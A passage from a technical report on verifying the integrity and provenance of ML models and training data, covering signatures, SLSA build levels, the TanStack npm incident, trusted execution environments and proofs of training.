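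If the hash is signed, an attacker who controls the hub also needs the signing key or account, or must persuade the integrator to accept a different one. The public key should therefore not come only from the place that supplies the file. In NVIDIA's published instructions, the user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate all from NGC. Someone who controlled NGC could replace all three, and a first-time user would have nothing to compare them with. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or confirmed its fingerprint with NVIDIA through another channel, would notice the change.

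What a signature shows also depends on whether the developer or the hub signs. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) explains that signing by the registry is easier for developers, but users then cannot detect malicious changes made while the registry handled the package. One design from OpenSSF has model hubs sign each model during upload and display its status as "signed". For the integrator, that status would support a claim about what the hub received from a logged-in account, but it would be weaker evidence about what left the developer's computer.

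### Files that the manifest does not cover

Signing and verification tools can ignore some files, and a successful check does not cover those files. IBM's command ignores the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its records, which is reasonable because those records differ between copies and the model does not need them. The signing software also has an option, described in Sigstore's *Releases*, to ignore files in the model's folder that are not listed in the manifest, so that the check covers only the listed files.

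Suppose the integrator once trained on release 2, and its training program saved a cache of the labels to speed up later runs. The cache is still in the folder. All 400,001 files of release 3 match the manifest, but the program reads the old cache instead of the new label file. The integrator then has a valid signature on release 3 and a model trained on release 2's labels. A strict check for extra files would have found the cache. A record of every file the program opened during training would also have shown it, along with any files loaded from another folder or the internet.

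The coalition lets users verify only the parts of a model they use, since a hub may offer the same weights in several formats. That is acceptable if the claim names those parts, because "the model is verified" would be too broad.

On Git-based hubs such as Hugging Face, the largest model hub, developers sign commits, which are recorded changes to a collection of files. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that a commit's signature authenticates only that change, and that signed commits may alternate with unsigned ones. A "verified" mark on the latest commit, which might correct a spelling mistake in the documentation, is therefore not evidence about weights uploaded in an earlier, unsigned commit.

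### The time between the check and the use

Suppose the integrator verifies the images on 9 March and begins training on 20 April. Between those dates, engineers copy the images to faster storage, where several people have permission to change them. The 9 March log supports a claim only about the files as they were that day. The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking files immediately after download and ideally again just before a program loads them into memory. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool for such checks on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines.

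*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) argues for checking model files before every use because insiders can alter them after delivery. It cites an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. The main obstacle is time. Hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters that is tiny by current standards, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. The usual method hashes the file in order, so extra processors don't help.

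Gan and Ghodsi's system divides the data into blocks and hashes them in parallel on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. One variant then hashes the results in pairs, repeatedly, until a single value remains. The system performs the check as the data arrive in the GPU's memory, which leaves little opportunity for a later substitution. Gan and Ghodsi measured speeds up to 269 times those of a conventional processor for models and up to 180 times for datasets. They assume that the user's verification software is secure, so an insider who can alter that software could still defeat the check.

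Datasets are harder to check at this stage than models. A training program shuffles the images, may mix them with images from other suppliers, and decodes, crops and resizes them on the way to the GPU. Sentry attaches a separate digest to each data point so that the data can still be verified after shuffling and mixing. For the pedestrian detector, it may be enough to use a simpler method, which is to check all the hashes at the start of the training run and make the storage read-only until the run ends. Neither method would reveal a bug that resizes the images without adjusting the labelled positions. The detector would then be trained on wrong positions even though every original file still matched the manifest.

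### Measurements of signing in practice

Schorlemmer and colleagues examined packages with at least five versions in four public registries. Their figures for 2023 show how signing fails when many people do it, though the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

| Registry | What developers signed | Signed | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java software) | Packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
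| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python software) | Packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central was the only one of the four registries that required signatures. Docker Hub scored perfectly because its tool prevents developers from uploading an invalid signature, so the researchers could count only whether one was present. PyPI dropped support for its older kind of signature in May 2023 and now accepts attestations based on Sigstore.

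On Hugging Face, developers had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and the site marked 296 of those signatures as verified. The site does not publish developers' keys, so Schorlemmer and colleagues could not determine why the others failed. On Maven Central and PyPI, where they could, more than 99% of failures involved the public key. Typically it had expired, or the researchers could not find it on any of the four key servers they searched. Some of these signatures were probably valid when the developer made them, because the study counted a signature as a failure if its key had since expired. But others were never valid, because among Maven artifacts with expired keys, developers had signed 16.8% after the expiry date.

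These figures suggest that an invalid signature on a public registry more often results from poor key management than from tampering. Whatever the cause, an invalid signature does not support the integrity claim. Missing signatures on models were so common in 2023 that the absence of one was almost no evidence about a particular model. But if a supplier has signed every previous release, a missing signature would be a reason for an integrator to pause and ask why.

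The study found that the SolarWinds attack and the government guidance that followed had no discernible effect on signing rates, whereas the registries' own rules had a clear effect. An integrator who wants signed datasets should therefore require signing in the contract.

*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) reports that 33.27% of 869,437 commits had a correct signature. But GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website. Without those commits and the ones made by automated accounts, 9.65% of the remaining 399,520 had a correct signature. The higher figure mostly reflects GitHub's use of its own key. A signature from that key is evidence that a change passed through GitHub, but little evidence that any developer controls a key.

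There seems to be no comparable count for a model hub since 2023. The old Hugging Face figures do not cover NVIDIA's catalogue, where signing is now routine, or measure how many users verify what they download. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* observes that a signature achieves its purpose only when someone verifies it.

### The algorithm as a dated assumption

Authors are most likely to leave out the condition that the algorithms are sound, because it is usually safe to assume. This condition needs a date because someone may later find an attack, even on an algorithm that experts have reviewed. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for standardisation by NIST and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's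 AI model had found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cut the expected work of recovering a private key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model took a few hours on one server to recover keys equivalent to the private ones behind two HAWK-256 test keys. An attacker with such a key could forge the owner's signature. Larger HAWK keys remained impractical to attack, but would have had to double in size to regain their intended strength. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

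Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the weakness affected no signatures in real use. Public competitions exist to find such weaknesses, and in that sense the review process worked. But an assurance argument that had cited "two years of expert review" as evidence for the scheme would have lost that support in a single day.

NIST's adopted standards are in a better position. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a new quantum attack on some problems of the kind that underlie ML-DSA, NIST's main signature standard for resisting quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against NIST's standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The panel also thought it reasonable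 to expect improvements to the attack soon. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

NIST's statement concerns the newer standards, but many current signatures use older algorithms such as RSA and ECDSA. Schorlemmer and colleagues found RSA, which dates from the 1970s, in 96% of the signatures on Maven Central, and Gan and Ghodsi give ECDSA as an example of what Sigstore uses. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both, and NIST urges organisations in the same statement to move away from such algorithms faster. Citing NIST's confidence in support of an ECDSA signature would therefore be a mistake.

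The integrator could instead write: "On 9 March 2026, no published attack made it practical to forge an ECDSA signature with this key size, or to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash." The evidence would be a named expert's review of the literature on that date. The integrator could also keep the manifest's SHA-256 hash in a dated record that neither it nor the supplier can alter. Then, if a later break of ECDSA let someone forge a signature on a different manifest and claim it was the original, that manifest's hash would not match the record.

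The supplier can also prepare for a change of algorithm. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) uses "crypto agility" for the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms while keeping systems secure and in operation. If only the signature algorithm has failed, the supplier can sign the same manifest again with a new algorithm and leave its 400,001 file hashes unchanged.

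## What a provenance attestation adds

A verified signature only ties a file to a key. A provenance attestation adds a signed account of how the file was made. In SLSA's format for software builds, the platform that ran the build issues this account, so the reader does not have to rely only on the developer. SLSA defines a build as any process that transforms input artifacts into output artifacts, so the term also covers a training run.

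### Reading the statement field by field

Suppose the integrator trains its pedestrian detector on a hosted platform that runs jobs for many customers. The platform issues this statement about the finished weights, in simplified and invented form:

```
subject
  detector-v1.weights    sha256: e83b...51d0
build definition
  build type             training job, version 1
  external parameters
    repository           integrator, pedestrian-detector
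    branch               main
    dataset              manifest-release-3.txt
  internal parameters
    machine              8 GPUs, type B
  resolved dependencies
    source code          git commit 4fd1...c27a
    dataset manifest     sha256: 7c1e...a904
    pretrained weights   sha256: 09bd...7e66
run details
  builder                hosted training service, standard machines
  run                    number 5127
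  started                20 April 2026, 08:14
  finished               23 April 2026, 02:40
```

For each field, the assessor should ask who recorded the fact and what could have misled them.

| Field | Who recorded it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Usually the job itself, which reports the hash of its own output | Malicious code in the job may have replaced the weights before computing the hash. |
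| External parameters | The platform, from the customer's request | The record may be accurate but the request wrong, such as a branch that nobody reviewed. |
| Internal parameters | The platform, from its own settings | The platform may be faulty or compromised. |
| Resolved dependencies | The platform, as far as it knows them | The job may have fetched other files. |
| Builder | The platform | The signer may have no authority to vouch for this platform. |
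| Run number and times | The platform | The run may have failed. |

SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted, because customers choose them. The platform must record them, and the reader must check them against a written expectation, for instance that release jobs use only the main branch and the release 3 manifest. An unexpected parameter, such as an extra folder of images, is a reason to reject the weights. The reader need not check the internal parameters, because the platform sets them and the reader already trusts the platform.

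Platforms compile the list of resolved dependencies on a best-effort basis, even at the highest current security level, so the list is poor evidence that the job used nothing else. For example, if the training script downloads 20,000 extra images while it runs, the platform should list them but may not detect them. If the integrator needs to claim "we trained only on release 3", it should add a record of every file that the job opened, or run the job without network access.

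The most important field is the builder, which represents everyone and everything the reader must trust to run the job faithfully and record it correctly, including the hardware and the people who operate the service. Under SLSA, readers should accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. For example, they should accept GitHub's signature for builds on its own service, GitHub Actions, but not for builds on Google's. The builder's documentation should list any fields, other than the subject, that the customer's job filled in and the platform did not check.

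Some influences on a build do not appear in any field of the attestation. For example, jobs often exchange files with a cache to avoid repeating downloads or computation. The format does not record these exchanges directly and relies on the platform to keep them safe.

### Build Levels 1 to 3

The provenance format has no field for a security level. The reader works out the level from the builder, so a platform whose modes differ in strength must give each mode its own builder name. SLSA currently defines three build levels, plus a Level 0 with no requirements.

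| Build Level | Requirement | Main protection | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The platform automatically generates provenance, which may be incomplete and unsigned. | Against mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code | The producer, and anyone who could have edited the statement since |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance. | Against tampering after the build | The platform, and every developer who can influence what runs in the build |
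| 3 | In addition, the platform prevents runs from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets out of reach of the build steps. | Against tampering during the build | The platform's operator, and whoever controls any shared build procedure |

Provenance at SLSA Level 1 is trivial to forge. Forging it at Level 2 takes a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy. At Level 3, an attacker must exploit a vulnerability that, according to the SLSA specification, most adversaries are not capable of exploiting.

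Level 2 is still useful because an impostor who publishes a package under a confusing name cannot obtain provenance from the genuine project's repository. But the developers control the build environment, so any developer who can influence the pipeline can compromise the result. Level 3 moves trust from the developers to the platform. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared build procedure instead of writing their own, and SLSA acknowledges that this transfers trust to whoever controls the shared procedure.

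The evidence that a platform meets a level comes from outside the attestation. In SLSA's example, a security engineer analyses the platform's design and implementation, and relying parties then accept its signing keys up to the level the analysis supports. A safety case that cites "Build Level 3" should therefore also cite the analysis and its date. If a supplier declares that it meets Level 3 without providing evidence, the integrator has only the supplier's word. SLSA suggests that customers prefer vendors with credible evidence, put the requirement in the contract, or ask for certification by an independent auditor.

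A SLSA level covers only one build. The detector's training run could meet Level 3 even though its pretrained weights came from a little-known account on a public hub. SLSA made each artifact's level independent of its dependencies because otherwise nobody could reach a level until every earlier supplier had. This is a reasonable way to encourage adoption, but the integrator still has to trace each important input separately.

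### The Source Track in version 1.2

A platform can faithfully build bad code. The first draft of SLSA had some requirements for managing source code, but version 1.0 dropped them to concentrate on builds. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) circulated as a release candidate in November 2025, covers source code again in a separate Source Track. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels:

1. The organisation keeps its source in a version-control system, which gives every revision a unique identifier.
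2. The system preserves an unbroken history. It also issues an attestation for each new revision that records when the change happened, who made it and which controls applied.
3. The system continuously enforces the organisation's own technical controls, for example that every change must pass certain tests.
4. Two trusted people must agree to every change on protected branches.

The source-control system can record these events directly because they happen inside it. It can record that a second account approved a change, but not whether the account's owner read the change.

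The levels apply only from the revision at which an organisation adopts them. If the image supplier keeps its label file under version control and adopts Level 4 in August 2025, its attestations don't cover how it managed labels entered between March and July. If the supplier switches a control off for a week, continuity for that control restarts from a later revision. Even when two people must approve each change, they can approve a batch of 5,000 labels in a minute, which is too fast to check each one.

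### Model training and datasets

SLSA states that its scheme can apply to any artifact, but the detailed rules come from software. Its list of current work contains two further tracks in draft, neither specific to models or datasets. The Build Environment track concerns tampering with the machines that run builds and calls for hardware attestation. Under the Dependency track, a platform would record each outside component as it arrives, along with the checks and admission rules the platform applied. An integrator could treat pretrained weights as such a component, but the draft does not prescribe any particular scan, so the record would not establish that the weights are free of planted behaviour.

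An integrator can already describe a training run in the build format, as in the invented statement above, but somebody must decide what to include. SLSA recommends moving settings into the source repository where possible, so that checking the source also checks the settings. For a training run, these would include the rules for resizing images and the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

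The format is less suited to datasets. The supplier's blur filter is a program, so a platform could run it as a build and attest to the result. But SLSA traces provenance back only as far as the "source", which it defines as an artifact that people directly wrote or reviewed. The most important facts about the images come from earlier steps that the build platform did not observe, when 14 cars drove through three cities and annotators marked what they saw.

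SLSA also notes that a vendor's product, unlike open-source software, has no public repository that a customer can compare with its provenance. The customer must therefore judge whether the vendor's claims are trustworthy.

### The TanStack incident of 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source components for building websites, which developers install from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, records that an attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 TanStack packages, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026. The versions came from the project's own release pipeline under its publishing identity, although nobody had modified the release procedure.

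InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's post-mortem. In outline, the attack had four steps:

1. An outsider proposed a code change, and one of the project's automated checks ran the outsider's code with more access than a stranger should have.
2. That code put altered files in a cache that the release pipeline also used.
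3. Maintainers later accepted unrelated, legitimate changes, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded the altered files.
4. During the test phase, the malicious code took a short-lived credential from the running pipeline and published packages directly to npm.

The attacker never stole the project's npm passwords or tokens. Installing one of the packages ran a program that collected credentials from the machine and tried to infect other packages. According to SLSA, the infection spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

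The attestations on the malicious packages were valid. They correctly named GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, TanStack's repository as the source, and its release procedure on the main branch as the process. A customer who expected these values and checked every field would have accepted the packages.

Both pipeline runs had failed. The malware broke the project's tests, so the pipeline skipped its normal publishing step, but the malicious code published the packages anyway. Standard tools for verifying SLSA provenance do not check whether a run succeeded. SLSA's maintainers write that monitoring for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

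The timing complicates such a check. According to the times in TanStack's *Postmortem*, npm received the first packages eight seconds before the first run ended, and the second set six seconds before the second run ended. Anyone who checked at the moment of publication would have seen a run still in progress, so a relying party would have to wait for the final result before accepting a package. A more careful attacker could have left the tests intact, and TanStack acknowledged that the attack might then have gone unnoticed for much longer.

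Outside researchers found the compromise within about 20 minutes, while TanStack had no internal alert. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, compared a malicious version of one package with its clean predecessor and found that it had 124 files instead of 101 and was 3.7 times as large when unpacked. A customer who compared releases might have noticed this, but a provenance check does not compare releases.

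### The dispute over the level

Kurmi, whose company StepSecurity was credited with the discovery, wrote that the packages carried valid Build Level 3 attestations. Several other reports described them the same way. SLSA's maintainers replied that npm's built-in provenance achieves only Level 2.

The maintainers are right on the definitions. Level 3 requires a platform to prevent one build from planting false entries in another's cache, and to keep signing credentials out of reach of the build steps. The attacker did both things these rules are meant to prevent. The lower rating also predates the attack, since SLSA described npm provenance as Level 2 in May 2023.

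The maintainers also claim that Level 3 isolation would have blocked this route. This follows almost directly from the requirements, because a platform that prevents cache poisoning is safe from attacks that depend on it. It is harder for an assessor to find out whether a platform advertised as Level 3 actually isolates its builds. The maintainers add that no level shows that the source code or build configuration was written with good intentions. The badly configured check that let the outsider in also falls outside SLSA's scope.

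Their reply is less clear about who writes a Level 2 statement. In one passage, the platform signs the provenance from its own control system, but in another, the builder generates it inside the environment that the build can influence. An assessor should assume the weaker arrangement unless the platform's documentation shows otherwise.

GitHub has since made this kind of attack harder. In June 2026, it limited how less trusted jobs can modify shared caches. Since May, maintainers have also had the option of requiring a person's approval before npm releases a package. Malicious packages with valid provenance have continued to appear. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package in August. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a further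 case in September.

### A separate claim about the pipeline

Kurmi observes that provenance confirms which pipeline produced an artifact but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended. An assurance argument should therefore contain two claims. For the detector, they might read:

- **Origin:** Run 5127 of the integrator's training pipeline produced the detector weights.
- **Pipeline integrity:** During run 5127, only the reviewed code, the listed inputs and the platform's documented settings influenced the weights.

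The attestation supports the origin claim. The integrator needs other evidence for pipeline integrity:

- a dated analysis of how the platform isolates jobs, caches and signing keys
- a review of who can start a job and what each job has permission to do
- the run's final status and log
- approval records for the source code, which Source Track attestations can supply
- a record of the files that the job opened

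The pipeline-integrity claim can fail without an attacker. A stale label cache, like the one left over from release 2, could supply the wrong labels to run 5127, and the attestation would still correctly list the release 3 manifest as an input.

A separate claim about pipeline integrity gives the reviewer a reason to ask about the cache. The integrator can then look for the fault in the platform's cache rules and the log of opened files, because checking the signature again will not reveal it.

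### Independent rebuilding

An attestation is one platform's account of a build. A second party can test that account by rebuilding the same source on separate machines and comparing the outputs. If the outputs match byte for byte, an attacker who tampered with the build must have affected both platforms in the same way.

SLSA calls a build "reproducible" if the same inputs always give identical output, and "verified reproducible" if two or more independent platforms have corroborated its provenance. A supplier can therefore truthfully call its build reproducible even if nobody has repeated it for the release being assessed. An assessor should ask who rebuilt that release and whether the hashes matched.

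Rebuilding the packages on independent machines could have exposed the TanStack attack. Those machines would not have loaded the project's altered cache, so their packages would have lacked the malware, and comparing them with the project's packages would have revealed the difference. According to SLSA, customers can also protect themselves by downloading packages from a trusted rebuilder instead of the original project.

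The method cannot detect a fault in inputs that both parties share. Two platforms that build the same malicious source code will produce the same malicious program. Rebuilders must also be independent, because a vulnerability in pipeline software they all use could let one attacker compromise them all. Owners of closed-source software may refuse to give outsiders the code.

Model training is harder to repeat exactly. Computers round results, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and in some operations the order varies between runs. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a tiny difference can grow over thousands of steps. Two runs with the same code and data may therefore produce weights files with different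 hashes, even if nobody tampered with either run.

Fixing the random seed removes some of the variation, and engineers can often force calculations into a fixed order, although this usually makes the run slower. Even then, a different GPU model or software version may round results differently. A rebuilder who wants an exact match may therefore need the same hardware and software as the original team, which makes the two platforms less independent. A full repeat also takes roughly as much computing time as the original run. The integrator cannot try to reproduce the pretrained weights unless the developer has released the training code and data.

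Some steps are still easy to repeat. If the supplier's blur filter is deterministic, an auditor with the original frames can rerun it and should get the same list of retained images.

For the trained detector, the integrator can compare behaviour instead of bytes. Suppose five repeat runs produce detectors that miss between 2.1% and 2.6% of pedestrians in a test set, and the original detector misses 2.4%. This supports the claim that the documented process produces a detector of about this quality. It is much weaker evidence that nobody tampered with the original weights. An attacker could have trained the original detector to ignore anyone carrying a particular symbol, and it could still miss only 2.4% if no pedestrian in the test images carries that symbol.

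## Attestations made by hardware and by cryptographic proof

A provenance statement about training run 5127 is only as trustworthy as the platform that issued it. Engineers have tried to replace trust in the platform's operator with a processor's signature, a rerun of part of the training, or a mathematical proof. These methods can show that a stated computation ran on stated inputs, but not that a dataset supplier's statements about streets and people are true.

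### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. Current versions can hold a whole virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Intel's TDX processors with Nvidia's GPUs. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory and its traffic with the GPU. It also signs a hash, called a "measurement", of the software loaded at launch. Certificates connect the signing key to the chip's manufacturer.

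The launch measurement identifies the software but not the training data. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend the signed report to cover the data and the result. Applied to run 5127, their procedure would work like this:

1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's software, including the training program, before starting it.
2. The training program hashes release 3 and the pretrained weights as it reads them. It trains the detector and hashes the finished weights.
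3. The program puts these hashes into a report, along with the name of the operation and a challenge. The challenge is a value from whoever requested the run, and it prevents the operator from passing off an old report as new.
4. The processor adds the launch measurement and seals the report. A separate protected program checks the seal and signs the report. Intel calls the signed result a quote.
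5. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge. It compares the launch measurement with a reference value for the expected software, and the other hashes with those of release 3, the pretrained weights and the delivered detector.

The verifier also checks the GPU's signed report on its own firmware and settings. For older GPUs that cannot produce this report, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that a TEE on the main processor recompute a random sample of the GPU's work.

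The launch measurement identifies the training program, but somebody still has to review what it does. A program with the resizing bug described earlier would produce a quote in which every hash matches.

### Laminator, Atlas and PAL\*M

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) was the first framework to use TEEs to attest to properties of models and datasets. It runs a Python script inside SGX, an older Intel design that protects a single program. The script can attest to the distribution of an attribute in a dataset, to a training run, to a model's accuracy, fairness or robustness on a test set, or to a single prediction. The verifier keeps a list of which script may assert which property, much like the profiles in Koch's design.

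Laminator also limits which files the program can open. This could have exposed the stale label cache from release 2, because the program could not have read an unlisted file. However, an operator can list a file as "allowed", which makes it readable without an integrity check, so a reviewer should ask for the list of allowed files.

Duddu and colleagues measured how much time attestation added to work already running in a TEE. It added at most 0.32% to training and 0.35% to accuracy tests. For single predictions it added between 39% and 3,955%, because the hardware needs roughly 30 milliseconds to attest and the smallest model needed less than one to predict. Using the hardware just once, to attest to an ordinary signing key, reduced the extra time for that model from 29.67 to 0.88 milliseconds. The models were small, with at most 14.7 million parameters, and ran without a GPU.

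Laminator attests to single operations, and *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links such operations into a history. It hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage, runs the stage in a TEE, and signs a record that includes the hash of the previous stage's record. A verifier can then trace a model back through fine-tuning to data preparation. The records use the C2PA format and go into a transparency log based on Sigstore's. In preliminary tests on two language models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time, but it did not cover computation on GPUs.

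Large datasets reopen the gap between check and use, because the training program reads records from an unprotected disk in random order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use and combines the results by multiplication:

*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*

Here *h* turns record *dᵢ* and its position *i* into a number, and *q* is a large prime. As a small example, if three images give 5, 7 and 11, and *q* is 13, their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by *q*. The remainder is the same whatever order the program reads the images in. If an attacker replaces the second image and its number becomes 9, the remainder changes to 1. Because *h* includes the position, the check also exposes an attacker who swaps the requested record for another genuine one.

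Chantasantitam and colleagues tested this with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The table gives their times with the dataset left on disk. Both columns include the overhead of running in a TEE.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Compute an attribute's distribution in a large text dataset | 331.7 min | 577.0 min |
| Train GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401.2 min | 425.0 min |
| Fine-tune Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 258.1 min | 261.7 min |
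| Evaluate Llama 3.1 on a multiple-choice test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min |

Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the operation, so it adds proportionally more time to quick operations. If the dataset fits in protected memory, the program can hash it once, and training GPT-2 then takes about three seconds longer. Attesting to training spread over many machines remains an open problem.

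### Physical attacks on attestation keys

Hardware attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000, and the researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status. Anyone with such a key can sign a convincing attestation quote for a computation that never ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The researchers also used extracted keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection. The attack requires physical access to the machine, according to SecurityWeek.

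SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations. Atlas had already excluded physical attacks from the threats it addressed. PAL\*M, which appeared three months after TEE.fail, also excludes them, specifically mentioning devices that intercept memory traffic. PAL\*M checks its protocol with a formal verification tool, but the result assumes that attackers cannot reach the hardware.

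An argument that relies on a quote therefore needs a side condition about physical access, and it is easy to write one that is too weak. "Nobody tampered with the machine that ran 5127" is insufficient, because a forger could use a key from a different machine. If the verifier accepts any genuine Intel key, the condition has to cover every such machine in the world. A better version has two parts:

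- The verifier accepts quotes only from listed machines in a named provider's data centre.
- Nobody with an interest in a false result has had physical access to those machines.

The evidence would be the provider's confirmation that it owns the machines, along with its access controls and records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also notes that users must trust cloud providers to secure the hardware. The condition fails if the dataset supplier runs its filter on a server in its own office, because the supplier could extract the key itself.

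### Replaying part of the training

A verifier can also check a training run without special hardware by repeating some of it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The trainer hands over the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved during training (checkpoints).

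The verifier picks a few segments of the training run, reruns each from one checkpoint to the next, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the reported checkpoint. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the test divides this distance by how far the weights moved during the segment. If they moved 10 units and the rerun ends 0.2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is 2%.

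Retraining is expensive, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test for every segment. They found that a model temporarily fits the data it has just trained on better than unseen data. For an example *d* and weights *W*, they define

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on *d*

where loss measures the model's error. Memorisation should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*. The test can also estimate how much data the trainer skipped. By definition, 10% of unseen examples have jumps in the lowest tenth of the unseen group. If only 2% of the supposed training examples fall in that range, the trainer skipped at most about 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%, of the segment.

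The trainer must also commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise it could choose starting weights close to the finished ones and invent a short, false training history.

These checks can take as little as 1.3% of the original computation, but they have no proven guarantee and the verifier has to see the data and weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. That is a serious gap if the concern is a few planted images. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the method also cannot reliably detect added data, since a model can fit all the declared examples and some undeclared ones too.

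Liu and Sharma's own system records a short fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every update, and replays a random 1% of updates during training. If replay were the only safeguard and each update were chosen independently, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false updates would be 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 1% for one false update, 63% for 100, and over 99% for 500. On a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

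A verifier can also ask whether a particular sample was in the training data. The integrator could use such a query to support the claim that its test images were not in the training data, although a hash-based query would miss a resized copy. To keep overhead low, the system relies on a disguised program that signs the records on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or alter this program undetected, and anyone who cites their certificate in an argument should state this assumption.

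### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For training, the proof shows that a known procedure, applied to data and starting weights with specified fingerprints, produced weights with a specified fingerprint. The data and weights can stay secret, but the procedure cannot, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. An assessor can therefore read the procedure and judge whether it is the right one.

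The trainer first publishes commitments, which are fingerprints that fix the hidden numbers. It then expresses the training as equations and answers random challenges about them. The challenges work because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. Two different straight lines, for example, meet at most once. If a dishonest trainer commits to the wrong line and the verifier checks one of a billion positions at random, the verifier has at most a one in a billion chance of missing the error. Real systems choose from far more positions and combine many such checks.

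Verifying a proof usually takes seconds or less and requires no trust in a chip maker, but producing one takes much longer. *zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first such proof for deep learning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the large model unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collected the performance figures below. The figures come from different hardware and settings, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

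| Computation proved | Parameters | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 min, plus 62 min for commitments | Liang and colleagues |
| One training step of VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 15 min, plus 4 min for commitments | Liang and colleagues |
| One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 2–4 min, plus 3–9 min for commitments | Xia and colleagues |
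| One evaluation of a finished language model | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s, plus 2–3 min for commitments | Liang and colleagues |

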